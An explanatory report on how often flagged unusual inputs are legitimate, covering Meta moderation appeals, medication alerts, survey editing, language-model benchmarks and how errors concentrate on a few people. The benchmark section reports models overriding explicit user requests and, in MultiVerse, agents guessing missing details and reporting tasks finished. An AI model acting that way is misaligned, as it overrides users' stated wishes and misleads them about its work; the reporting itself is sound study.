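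Together, the sample and the appeal figures give a rough estimate of how many mistakes appeals miss. If 10% of Facebook's removals in the EU in early 2025 were wrong, as in the later worldwide sample, then the 3.3% that Facebook restored after appeals were about a third of the mistakes. The other 6.7 percentage points must come from the 90.5% of removals that nobody contested, so about 7% of those were wrong, compared with 35% of the contested ones. On these assumptions, contested removals were about five times as likely to be wrong as uncontested ones, but most wrong removals were never contested.

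This calculation mixes regions and periods, and it relies on the judgment of Meta's reviewers, who apply Meta's own rules and may misread a joke or a local expression just as the original moderator did. The sample also does not yet cover every type of enforcement. The published precision is an average that mainly reflects the most common removals, so it could hide a much worse rate for a rare type of violation. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Meta therefore estimates precision separately for each type of violation when it counts its mistakes.

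An average over several months can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

The DSA also requires platforms to report the precision of their automated moderation, but those figures are harder to interpret. For the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues list 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram, well above the worldwide results from Meta's samples. The gap may reflect differences between Europe and the rest of the world, and between software and human moderators. But Meta may also have used a different reference standard, possibly counting every removal it did not restore as correct. It restored 4.1% of automated removals in the previous half-year, which would give a precision of about 96% by that standard.

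YouTube reported 86% precision for automated moderation of user content, the lowest of the eight platforms, yet it reversed only 9.6% of complaints. At face value, about 14% of its automated removals were wrong, so users who complained were less likely to have been wronged than affected users in general, which would be odd. YouTube may reject many valid complaints, or the two figures may cover different decisions. Unfounded complaints could also lower the reversal rate, and YouTube suspended 1.5 million users in the same six months for repeatedly filing them. Its low reversal rate is therefore not good evidence that it makes few mistakes.

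The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the DSA already requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. An auditor with access to removed posts could check a random sample of the uncontested ones. If 7% of 1,000 such posts were permitted, the sampling error would be about 1.6 percentage points either way. Combined with the appeal figures, this result would narrow the range for Facebook from 3.3%–94% to about 8%–11%, if the auditor judged the posts correctly.

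## Medical orders and survey answers: expert review of unusual entries

Hospitals and statistical offices can check flagged entries whether or not anyone complains. Specialists compare each entry they review with other records and decide whether it is legitimate. They count a survey answer as legitimate if it is accurate, and a medical order if it is right for the patient, because a dose can be harmful even when the doctor intended it.

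### How doctors override a warning

*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software compares it with the patient's record and a database of rules. The software shows an alert if, for instance, the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug or already takes something that interacts with it. The doctor can change the order, cancel it, or override the alert and keep it, often after choosing a reason such as "will monitor". The rules don't measure how rare an order is, so two drugs can trigger an alert even if thousands of people take them together.

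Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts on about two million outpatient orders. Doctors overrode 82,889 of the alerts (53%), and reviewers judged about half of those overrides appropriate, according to HealthExec's *Study*. An appropriate override means the order was sound, so at least 26% of the alerts were on legitimate orders. The reviewers did not judge the 47% of alerts that doctors accepted. If all of those were also on legitimate orders, the legitimate share would be 74%.

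A doctor accepting an alert is weak evidence that the alert was right. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes many doctors who dropped an order after an alert and later prescribed the same thing. The study counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of overrides and lists Nanji's results by type of alert. The last column below shows the result of the same reasoning for each type.

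| Reason for the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Legitimate share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 77% | 92% | 71–94% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 23–95% |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85% | 57% | 48–63% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 31–52% |
| Interaction with another drug | 60% | 12% | 7–47% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 9–31% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. This difference would not show up in the override rate alone. Doctors' reasons for overriding allergy alerts include that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction or did not have the allergy, so many of these alerts probably come from poor records.

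### How much depends on the reviewers

Reviewers in Nanji's outpatient study judged 12% of the interaction alert overrides appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covers primary care practices in the same three years, reviewers judged 338 of 496 (68%) appropriate. Those practices had already removed unimportant alerts, which should, if anything, have made appropriate overrides rarer. The sample was not typical, because the researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 doctors who overrode most often, but this alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

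Differences in the reviewers' criteria probably explain much of the variation in how many overrides they approved. Each research team in Poly and colleagues' review wrote its own criteria, based on guidelines and clinical experience. A team that accepts a doctor's stated plan to monitor the patient will approve more overrides than one that looks for evidence of the monitoring.

Reviewers within each study agreed closely. Poly and colleagues report values of *kappa*, a measure of agreement beyond chance, between 0.79 and 0.97. If two reviewers each approve 80% of overrides at random, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A kappa of 0.8 means that they close 80% of the gap between 68% and 100%, and so agree on about 94% of cases. Such close agreement shows that the reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but two reviewers can share a criterion that is too strict or too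 lenient.

Some evidence suggests that the verdicts reflect real risk. Five of the 23 studies looked at whether patients' drugs harmed them, and Poly and colleagues list an increase in harm after inappropriate overrides for all five.

### Prescriptions that are statistically unusual

Some newer software learns from past records what doctors usually prescribe for similar patients, then flags orders that are very improbable, as *Better medicine through machine learning* explains. This approach rests on the hypothesis that unusual care is wrong often enough to make alerts worthwhile, which Hauskrecht (2013) sets out in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*. But he acknowledges that unusual care "does not always correspond to a helpful clinical alert".

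Schiff, Volk and Volodarskaya (2017), in *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, tested MedAware, a commercial system of this kind, on the records of 747,985 outpatients, and it generated 15,693 alerts. The researchers chose 300 charts for review, and about 75% of the alerts they reviewed pointed to possible errors. Graafsma and colleagues give the count as 96 of 126 alerts, or 76%, so the final calculation may have left out some of the charts. Reviewers rated three quarters of the valid alerts as having medium or high clinical value.

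About a quarter of these flagged prescriptions were therefore legitimate. Of the medical evidence, this comes closest to showing how often unusual inputs are right, but the system flagged only extreme cases, producing about two alerts per 100 patients. A lower threshold would also have flagged prescriptions that were less unusual, and a larger share of those would presumably have been legitimate.

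Later results are similar. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes a study at two Boston medical centres in which MedAware generated 10,668 alerts. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a random sample clinically valid, so about 20% of the sampled alerts flagged legitimate orders.

These figures may understate how often the doctor was right. If a doctor had a good reason for a strange prescription but didn't write it down, a reviewer reading the chart could easily count it as a possible error. Reviewers also know what most doctors prescribe, so they may suspect the same prescriptions that the software flags.

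However, experts and software don't always agree even on what is unusual. *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions* (Hogue, 2020) describes a test in which 25 hospital pharmacists rated 12,471 orders as typical or atypical. According to Graafsma and colleagues, the pharmacists rated as atypical only 35% of the orders that the model flagged, and the model flagged only 26% of the orders that the pharmacists rated as atypical. The pharmacists were judging whether orders were unusual, not whether they were mistaken, so the other 65% of flagged orders is not a legitimate share in the sense used here.

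In a hospital department in Israel, reviewers judged 85% of MedAware's alerts clinically relevant, compared with 16% of alerts from the hospital's older rules. About 60% of MedAware's alerts came from monitoring patients after the prescription, for example when a new test result made a drug unsafe, so most did not concern an order that was unusual when the doctor entered it.

The older rules also generated alerts on 37.1% of prescriptions, compared with 0.4% for MedAware. If the relevance rates hold for all alerts, the old rules gave about 59 relevant alerts per 1,000 prescriptions and MedAware gave between three and four. Each MedAware alert was over eight times as likely to lead to a prescribing change (43% compared with 5.3%), which *Partnerships to advance patient safety* describes as over eight times as many changes. In total, the old rules prompted about 11 times as many changes as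 MedAware. A system can have a low share of legitimate entries among its flags because it fails to flag most problems.

Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for medication error detection*, reviewed 22 studies and found that systems which look for anomalies without labelled examples often had a precision above 75%, but that nobody had systematically evaluated their recall, the share of all errors that they catch. Measuring recall would require experts to review orders that the software had not flagged.

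Those experts would miss errors too. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), pharmacists working alone missed 45% of inappropriate prescriptions. With warnings from a language model, they missed 2%. But they also accepted five of the model's 15 false alarms, which suggests that a warning can influence the person checking it.

If Schiff's reviewers had wrongly accepted a third of the false alerts and never rejected a correct alert, a measured legitimate share of 25% would correspond to a true share of 37.5%. This is only an illustration, because fifteen false alarms in a different task are too few to justify adjusting the measured share. A study could avoid the problem by mixing flagged and unflagged orders and not telling reviewers which were which.

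### Orders cancelled within minutes

A reviewer may see nothing wrong with a common painkiller ordered for the wrong patient, but the doctor knows who it was meant for and often cancels it quickly. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) used this behaviour to detect mistakes. Their *retract-and-reorder* measure searches hospital logs for orders that a clinician cancels within 10 minutes and then places for a different patient within the next 10. This sequence suggests that the person made a slip, unlike an undone autocorrection, which suggests that the software misjudged the person's input.

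To test the measure, the researchers phoned clinicians soon after each signal. They confirmed 170 of 223 signals as wrong-patient orders (76.2%, 95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%). Interviews across three health systems confirmed between 76.2% and 81.2% of signals, according to *Measure Worksheet 2723*, an evaluation by the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of healthcare quality. Some signals are coincidences, as when a clinician cancels a duplicate order and then orders the same thing for the next patient.

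Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. That is 58 per 100,000 orders, and one in 37 inpatients had an order meant for someone else, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

A quick cancellation alone is weaker evidence of a slip. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study in which 66% of drug orders cancelled within 45 minutes were errors. In their own health system, clinicians cancelled 385,965 orders within half an hour in 2018. They re-entered 3% of these for another patient and 29% for the same patient with a detail changed, such as the dose.

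The changed detail shows what the mistake was, which might also be true when people quickly reword a request to a chatbot. When Spector and colleagues looked for changes in how often a patient should take a drug, interviews confirmed 130 of 151 signals (86%) as errors. Clinicians may also change an order because a test result has arrived or the pharmacy stocks a different strength. Two reviewers classified each interview and counted uncertain cases as false signals, so the percentage is slightly conservative.

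The interviews, held within hours of each error, also found that 80.6% of the wrong-patient orders they covered followed an interruption, while only 10.6% came from clicking on the name next to the intended one. Focus groups and surveys had suggested that these misclicks were the cause. A chart reviewer could not have discovered the actual cause from the order.

### Testing a confirmation step

Adelman and colleagues then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three versions of the ordering software and examined 901,776 ordering sessions. One version showed the patient's name, gender and age and required a click to confirm them. Another made the clinician type the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering. The control version had neither step.

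The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder signal by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing the details reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). Clinicians may have clicked through the confirmation out of habit, while typing forced them to check who the patient was. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that a similar typing step reduced signals by 35% in a later eight-week project.

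The typing step may have reduced real errors by a larger percentage than it reduced signals. If about 24% of signals were false and the typing step did not affect those, a 40% fall in all signals would mean that wrong-patient orders fell by about 52%. But the measure counts only mistakes that clinicians catch themselves. Clinicians who have just confirmed the patient's details might be less likely to check again, which would reduce the signals without preventing errors. One of the National Quality Forum's reviewers was also concerned that the link between these caught errors and the ones that reach patients is unclear.

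Both confirmation steps apply to every patient, not only to suspicious orders. At 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, about 1,700 orders are correct for each wrong one, so nearly every confirmation is unnecessary.

### Checking improbable survey answers

Statistical offices that survey businesses and households also have to decide which answers to question. If a form asks for turnover in thousands of pounds and a firm answers in pounds, its turnover will appear a thousand times too large. To catch such mistakes, offices run automatic checks, known as *edits*, which flag values far from those of similar firms or from the same firm's previous answer. Staff then re-examine the form or contact the respondent.

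According to Statistics Canada's *Quality Guidelines*, the precision of these checks (the share of flagged answers that are mistakes, which statisticians call the *hit rate*) is often as low as 20–30%. In those cases, 70–80% of the flagged answers were legitimate, roughly the reverse of the result for MedAware. The survey checks may flag less extreme values, and a business can really double its sales or close a factory.

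An office may count a hit whenever staff change a value, which can be misleading. If staff can't reach the respondent and replace a surprising but true figure with a more plausible one, the false correction counts as a hit. Respondents may also agree to a change to end the call sooner. The true share of legitimate answers could then be higher than the hit rate implies. It could be lower if staff fail to confirm some errors.

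Drawing on numerous evaluations, Granquist (1997) argues in *The New View on Editing* that the high cost of checks and calls "cannot be justified by quality improvement", though many statistical offices once assumed that more of them would produce better statistics. One reason is that a few large errors often account for most of the change in the published estimates. Correcting a small café's turnover makes little difference to a national total, even if the original figure was wrong.

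Granquist and Kovar therefore favoured *selective editing*, in which staff review only some of the flagged answers. *Quantifying Measurement Errors in Partially Edited Business Survey Data* explains that the aim is to focus on suspected errors that could have major effects. Suppose a check costs £20, and the office values removing an error at £1,000 for a large manufacturer and £10 for a café. If each flagged answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, a check is worth £200 on average for the manufacturer and £2 for the café, so only the manufacturer's answer is worth checking, even though the hit rate is the same for both.

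An office can raise its hit rate by flagging only the most blatant errors, so it also needs to know which errors it misses. *A Generic Tool to Assess Impact of Changing Edit Rules* describes a method for testing looser checks, using a UK business survey for 2007 as its example. The method compares the savings from fewer flags with the proportion of errors missed and the resulting bias in the estimates.

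*Probability-Sampling Approach to Editing* proposes combining selective editing with a random sample, and its simulations support this approach. An office might check the 500 most influential answers and a random 2% of the remaining 10,000. If it found errors in 10 of those 200 sampled answers, each would represent 50 of the 10,000, so the office would estimate that about 500 were wrong. The sample would also include unusual answers that the automatic checks had passed, which are needed to estimate how often unusual answers are legitimate.

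## Language models: tests with deliberately unusual requests

Hospitals and statistical offices have to investigate an unusual entry to find out whether it was right. Researchers who test language models can avoid such investigations by writing the unusual requests themselves. If a researcher asks for an essay without paragraph breaks and the model adds them anyway, the model has overridden a request that was certainly intended.

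A test of this kind measures how often a model overrides unusual requests that people intend. It can't show how often people intend such requests, because the researchers decide that in advance. It also can't show what share of a model's corrections in real use would change something the user intended, because that share depends on how common mistakes are.

### Requests that go against training habits

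*Inverse IFEval*, by Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), is the broadest test. They argue that language models pick up habits from the example answers they are trained on, because those answers are nearly always accurate, tidy and well formatted. The researchers listed these habits and, with the help of language models, wrote 1,012 questions that ask for the opposite, half in English and half in Chinese. They tested 22 models on the questions and used other language models to grade the answers.

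| Type of question | What the model has to do | Range of scores in English |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Point out that the question itself contains a mistake | 6–66% |
| Intentional textual flaws | Include a set number of typos or grammatical errors | 14–88% |
| Code without comments | Write code with no explanatory notes | 62–86% |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks | 16–73% |
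| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answer ten easy questions and get only five right | 0–94% |
| Instructional induction | Answer a simple question that looks like a classic problem | 38–71% |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Follow only the last of several instructions that replace each other | 40–85% |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a passage that contains a false statement | 46–85% |

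The best model in English, OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting, scored 75.7% overall. The other 24.3% may include failed attempts to comply as well as requests it overrode. In one question about textual flaws, the user asks for a three-sentence explanation of why we stop at red lights, with one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus put four misspellings in the third sentence ("colur", "chosn", "naturaly" and "safty"), so it failed the question, but it was clearly following the request for typos. By contrast, ByteDance's Doubao model gave five correct answers when asked to get only one of five questions right. The published scores count both as failures, so the failure rates overstate how often models override requests.

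Question correction tests for the opposite error, taking every question exactly as written. In the example in the paper's appendix, one workshop assembles 36 televisions a day and another assembles 40, and the user asks how many they assemble in total in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options are 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. A good response points out that none of these is right, so a model that picks one fails.

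Some models are much better at avoiding one error than the other. The open model GPT-OSS-120B had the highest score on question correction in English (65.9%) but scored only 32.6% on deliberately incorrect answers. Claude 4 Opus had the reverse pattern, with 29.6% and 90.3%. But o3-mini scored high on both (62.6% and 93.9%), so doing well on one doesn't require doing badly on the other. Leaving out question correction, which tests mistakes rather than unusual wishes, would raise o3's overall score in English only from 75.7% to about 77.5%.

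Models that reason before answering generally did better. In English, the reasoning version of Alibaba's larger Qwen3 model scored 54.2% and the ordinary version scored 40.3%. In Chinese, they scored 70.6% and 43.3%. The researchers suggest that reasoning gives a model a chance to notice that a request differs from the usual ones. But on question correction in English, the reasoning version scored only 5.9%, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary version. A smaller pair of Qwen3 models showed the same pattern in both languages. The versions probably also differ in their training, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

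A model can also detect a flaw in a question and still answer as if there were none. One question describes a cup that weighs 150 grams when full of water and 100 grams after someone pours out two thirds of the water. Claude 4 Opus calculated that the empty cup weighs 75 grams and found that this was not among the options. It then chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value".

Models often failed a question on some attempts but not others. When the researchers took 32 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest grade, four of five models scored near or above 90%. Part of that gain may come from grading errors. The graders were right 98% of the time, and if they wrongly passed 2% of bad answers at random, they would pass at least one of 32 bad answers about half the time.

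The requests are also artificial. *Inverse IFEval* compares them to IQ test questions, which people don't meet in daily life, and does not claim that the requests are useful in themselves. It argues that real users will always make some requests that training didn't cover, and that the benchmark measures how well models handle these. This is plausible, but people with odd requests usually have a reason and often explain it, which may make their requests easier to follow.

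The 2025 scores are out of date. More recent ones come from ByteDance, whose researchers helped create the benchmark. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*, which compares the company's 2026 models with competitors from late 2025, lists these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.6% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% |

The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives the same score for Gemini 3 Flash. Google's models improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 70.6% in English and 74.5% in Chinese in the original test. OpenAI's models did not obviously improve on GPT-5, which had already scored 73.7% and 76.0%. ByteDance doesn't state how it combined the two languages, so small differences mean little. Scores for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 don't appear to be public.

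### Famous puzzles with a small change

A model can also answer a better-known question instead of the similar one it was asked. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious.

One of the original problems involves an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, leaving them all maroon.

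All ten models did worse on the altered puzzles than on the originals, even though the altered ones were easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% of the originals and 62.9% of the altered puzzles, and GPT-4o solved 75.3% and 19.6%. OpenAI's o3 had the smallest gap, with 87.6% and 74.2%. The gap ranged from 13 to 62 percentage points in the published table, although the paper's text gives a smaller range.

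Four people read the models' solutions to see what had gone wrong. OpenAI's o1 got 39 of the altered puzzles wrong, and 22 of those wrong solutions were almost the same as the solution to the original puzzle. These are the clearest examples of a model answering the famous question instead of the one asked. Unlike a voice assistant that keeps a list of the requests it rewrites, the model leaves no record here that it has replaced the question.

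To check that the models could do the easy reasoning, Malek and colleagues reworded 64 of the altered puzzles so that they no longer looked like the originals. The chameleons, for instance, became football fans who change teams. Every model did better on the reworded versions, by 5 percentage points (o3) to 19 (GPT-4o), so the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the errors. The true effect may be larger, because a reworded puzzle still has the structure of the original.

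No one appears to have published a rerun of these puzzles on 2026 models, but *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with riddles. One of its 30 riddles is about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so the riddle no longer needs a trick answer.

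The nine models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. The 100 people who took the same test did better on the altered riddles (80.5% correct) than on the real ones (50.5%).

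Memorization seems to explain part of this pattern. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

None of the models reasoned before answering in this test. Reasoning models did better on the altered puzzles in 2025, so the same models would probably score above 50.7% with reasoning switched on. The wording also suggests a trick question, since "How is this possible?" is an odd question about someone who arrives on Friday and leaves on Monday.

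Models do much better when a request states that something is unusual. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) described penalty shootouts with strange rules, such as a point for every miss, and asked models who had won. The two reasoning models they tested were right every time, and the others were right about 90% of the time, even though all the models were fairly old. The prompt called the game "absurd soccer" and spelled out the rules, so they were clearly intentional, whereas the only sign of the change in the chameleon puzzle is one number.

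That number could also be a mistake. Some people who enter the altered version may have meant the famous one, just as some people who type a rare word may have meant a common one that closely resembles it. The researchers could score the famous answer as wrong because they knew that every altered puzzle was intentional, but an assistant that receives the same text from a stranger can't be sure the change was intended.

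### Requests that don't match what the user wants

Other tests from 2026 start with requests that poorly express what the user wants. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (*Beyond Oracle Communication*, 2026) took tasks from existing tests of shopping and customer-service agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks). They rewrote each opening request so that it left out a requirement, gave a wrong detail, relied on a false assumption or was unclear.

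To check a rewritten request, the researchers required two language models to identify the same difference between it and the user's real aim. They then carried out both versions and compared the results. For example, a wrong detail had to change the result, while bad phrasing alone had to leave it the same.

During the test, the agent can question a simulated user who has limited patience. Each question uses up some of that patience, and proposing the wrong solution uses up more. The user may also change their mind during the test without saying so. The table shows how often an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro achieved what the user really wanted.

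| Task | Agent never asks | Simple method of asking | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Retail customer service | 49.9% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Airline customer service | 46.6% | 55.3% | 59.5% |

Asking questions helped much less with shopping than with customer service. One reason may be that the agents asked about the wrong things. With the simple method, only 36% of shopping questions were about something the user wanted but had not yet made clear, compared with 59% in retail customer service. One of the more elaborate methods succeeded at 45.6% of shopping tasks, which was worse than never asking. Questions therefore help only if the agent can tell which part of the request is in doubt.

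This test can detect an agent that follows a mistaken request too literally. It has little power to detect false corrections, because none of its requests are both clear and correct. An agent that distrusted every request would lose some of the user's patience, but the test would otherwise do little to reveal the problem. Except for question correction, the tests of training habits have the reverse limitation, since they can detect false corrections but have little power to detect an agent that is too literal.

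Zhang, Chao and colleagues also examined records from a working agent service and found that the request didn't match the user's aim in 23.7% of the sessions on which two judges agreed. That figure covers all kinds of requests, so it can't be used to estimate how many unusual ones were intended.

### Asking for what only the user knows

A request can also be correct but lack a detail the agent needs. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks her agent to reply to her husband's email and arrange a different time for dinner. Her preferred time isn't in her email, calendar or any other service the agent can search, so the agent has to ask her.

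The benchmark simulates 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe. In 100 of its tasks, a simulated user holds the missing information and reveals it only if the agent asks or, in some cases, states a wrong value that the user can correct. The researchers ran each of twelve models on these tasks three times in each of five software setups, for a total of 18,000 attempts.

In 29.5% of the attempts, the agent finished without consulting the user, even though its instructions told it to ask for anything it couldn't find. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded. The successes usually happened because a default choice was right or something in the user's files suggested the answer. When the user replied, 50.5% of attempts succeeded. Some of that difference may be because stronger models ask more often, but an agent that doesn't ask is unlikely to succeed on tasks designed this way.

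The models varied widely in how often they consulted the user. GPT-6 Astra did so in 96.2% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%. Models that consulted the user did not always ask for the missing information. The researchers read 30 first messages from Claude Fable 5 and found that it asked for this information in 22. In some of the others, it guessed and reported that the task was finished.

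The 29.5% comes from tasks that a randomly chosen model had failed without help and that were designed to be difficult because they require consulting the user. It therefore doesn't estimate how often agents guess in ordinary use. Most everyday requests probably need no question, and these tasks can't measure how often an agent would ask an unnecessary one.

Another part of *MultiVerse* does test whether agents override explicit wishes. Its tasks include instructions about how to do the work, such as what to check first or how to format the final message. In 30.6% of failed attempts on these tasks, the agent achieved the right result but broke at least one instruction, which a check of the result alone would miss. As with the missing details, though, *MultiVerse* selected instructions that had made a model fail.

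The tests can detect different errors, depending on how the user's words relate to what the user wants.

| Kind of test | The user's words | Error it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that reverse training habits | Match the aim | Overriding a true wish |
| Questions with no right answer among the options | Contain a mistake | Obeying a slip |
| Altered puzzles and riddles | Match the aim | Overriding a true wish |
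| Requests rewritten to misstate the aim | Wrong, incomplete or unclear | Obeying a slip |
| Tasks with a missing detail | Correct but incomplete | Guessing instead of asking |
| Tasks with instructions on how to act | Match the aim | Overriding a true wish |

A fairer test of judgement would have two simulated users make the same unusual request, one deliberately and one by mistake, and give the model different context for each. A model that always took requests literally, or always assumed a mistake, would then fail one of the two users. None of these benchmarks pairs its requests this way.

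### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI companies also publish guidelines on how their models should interpret requests. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, without taking it too literally or too liberally. Claude should avoid assuming too much about what people really want, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI's Model Spec asks the company's models to follow explicit instructions and reasonably consider the intent behind them without overstepping. It also treats the consequences of a wrong assumption as a reason to ask first.

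Neither company sets a probability above which a model should treat an input as a slip. Many of the requests in these tests don't need such a threshold. A person who asks for exactly three typos has made their wish explicit, and both sets of guidelines favour following it. The altered chameleon puzzle is harder because nothing in it shows whether the change was deliberate. A model could answer the puzzle as written and add one sentence saying that the well-known version starts with 13 purple chameleons and has a different answer. That would serve both users who intended the change and users who didn't. An agent that has to send an email or issue a refund often can't cover both possibilities, so it has more reason to ask.

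## How a low average error rate can hide repeated errors on a few people

Benchmark scores, like most of the rates in the earlier sections, are averages over inputs, so they can't show whether errors are spread evenly or keep happening to the same people. Suppose 1,000 people each enter 100 legitimate inputs, and a system falsely corrects 1,000 of the 100,000, an error rate of 1%. Each person might have one error, or 980 people might each have an error rate of 0.2% and the other 20 a rate of 40.2%. In the second case, the 980 would have 196 errors in total and the 20 would have 804, so 2% of the people would have about 80% of the errors.

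Something like the second pattern is likely when software judges inputs by how common they are. An input is often unusual because of a lasting fact about the person, such as a rare name, a dialect, a diet or a disability. That fact affects many of the person's inputs, and software that relies on the same data each time will usually treat them the same way. The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024) reports that phones generally try to change Cathal Wogan's first name to "Cathedral" or "Catholic". A patient who needs an unusually large dose of a drug could set off the same alert at every renewal. The person in the earlier example whose surname is a rare word could also face the same error repeatedly.

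Official records can also cause repeated errors for the same person. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of methods for matching records, describes a Georgia law that could put a voter's registration on hold if another agency had spelled the name differently. Until someone fixes one of the two records, every new comparison will produce the same mismatch.

### Measuring the concentration

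The most direct approach is to calculate each person's error rate and look at the whole distribution. In the second pattern, most people have no errors, while someone at the 99th percentile has an error rate of about 40%.

More simply, an operator could calculate the share of errors that fall on the few people who are worst affected. *Beyond Recognition* (2026) makes the same calculation for lines of text in a test of software that reads Arabic manuscripts. The worst 10% of lines contained 22% of the errors the software could have avoided, and the worst half contained 76%, so the errors were spread fairly broadly.

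Errors within a person may also be correlated. Pick one of the 1,000 errors at random in the second pattern, then look at another input from the same person. There is an 80.4% chance that the person is one of the 20, whose other inputs each have a 40.2% chance of being wrong, and a 19.6% chance that it is someone with a rate of 0.2%. The chance that the other input is also wrong is therefore

0.804 × 0.402 + 0.196 × 0.002 ≈ 32%,

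compared with 1% if errors had nothing to do with the person. Statisticians rescale this to a correlation that is 0 when errors are unrelated to the person and 1 when each person has either all of their inputs falsely corrected or none. Here it is (0.32 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.32.

| | One error each | Everyone has the same 1% risk | 20 people at 40.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no errors | 0% | 37% | 80% |
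| Errors borne by the worst-off 2% | 2% | 8% | 80% |
| Chance of another error, given one | 0% | 1% | 32% |

The middle column shows that even a system that treats everyone alike won't give each person exactly one error. Some people get more errors than others by chance, and chance matters more when each person has few inputs. With 10 inputs each and the same 1% risk per input, about 90% of people would have no errors, and the other 10% would have all of them. A system could therefore treat everyone alike even if a tenth of its users had all the errors.

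To tell bad luck from a lasting problem, an operator can use half of each person's inputs to find the people with the highest error rates, then calculate the error rate for those people on the other half. That rate will be about 1% if they were only unlucky, but still about 40% if the problem is lasting, as in the second pattern.

Small studies are also unreliable when errors are concentrated in a few people. A random sample of 45 people, the number in Fowler and colleagues' keyboard test, would have a 40% chance of including none of the 2% of users with the most errors. In that case, the researchers would measure an error rate of about 0.2%, which is about a fifth of the true rate.

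*Average Individual Fairness* (Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2019) turns per-person error rates into a formal requirement. It defines a person's error rate as the average over the many decisions a system makes about that person. A system meets the standard if all but a fraction β of people have error rates within a distance α of some common value. The choice of β matters. At 2%, the second pattern passes because the 20 people the system fails are exactly the fraction that the standard allows to be left out.

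Kearns and colleagues also explain why comparing error rates between groups isn't enough. In their example, a society has equal numbers of blue men, green men, blue women and green women. Its courts jail every innocent blue man and green woman, but no innocent green men or blue women. The false-positive rate is therefore 50% for men, women, blue people and green people, which they call "cold comfort" to a blue man.

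### Names

A spellchecker whose dictionary lacks a person's name usually underlines it every time, which is a 100% error rate for that name. That person's error rate over all the words they type can still be low. If their name makes up one in 200 of those words, flagging it every time adds only half a percentage point to their overall rate. An operator therefore needs to check the error rate for each recurring input as well as each person's average.

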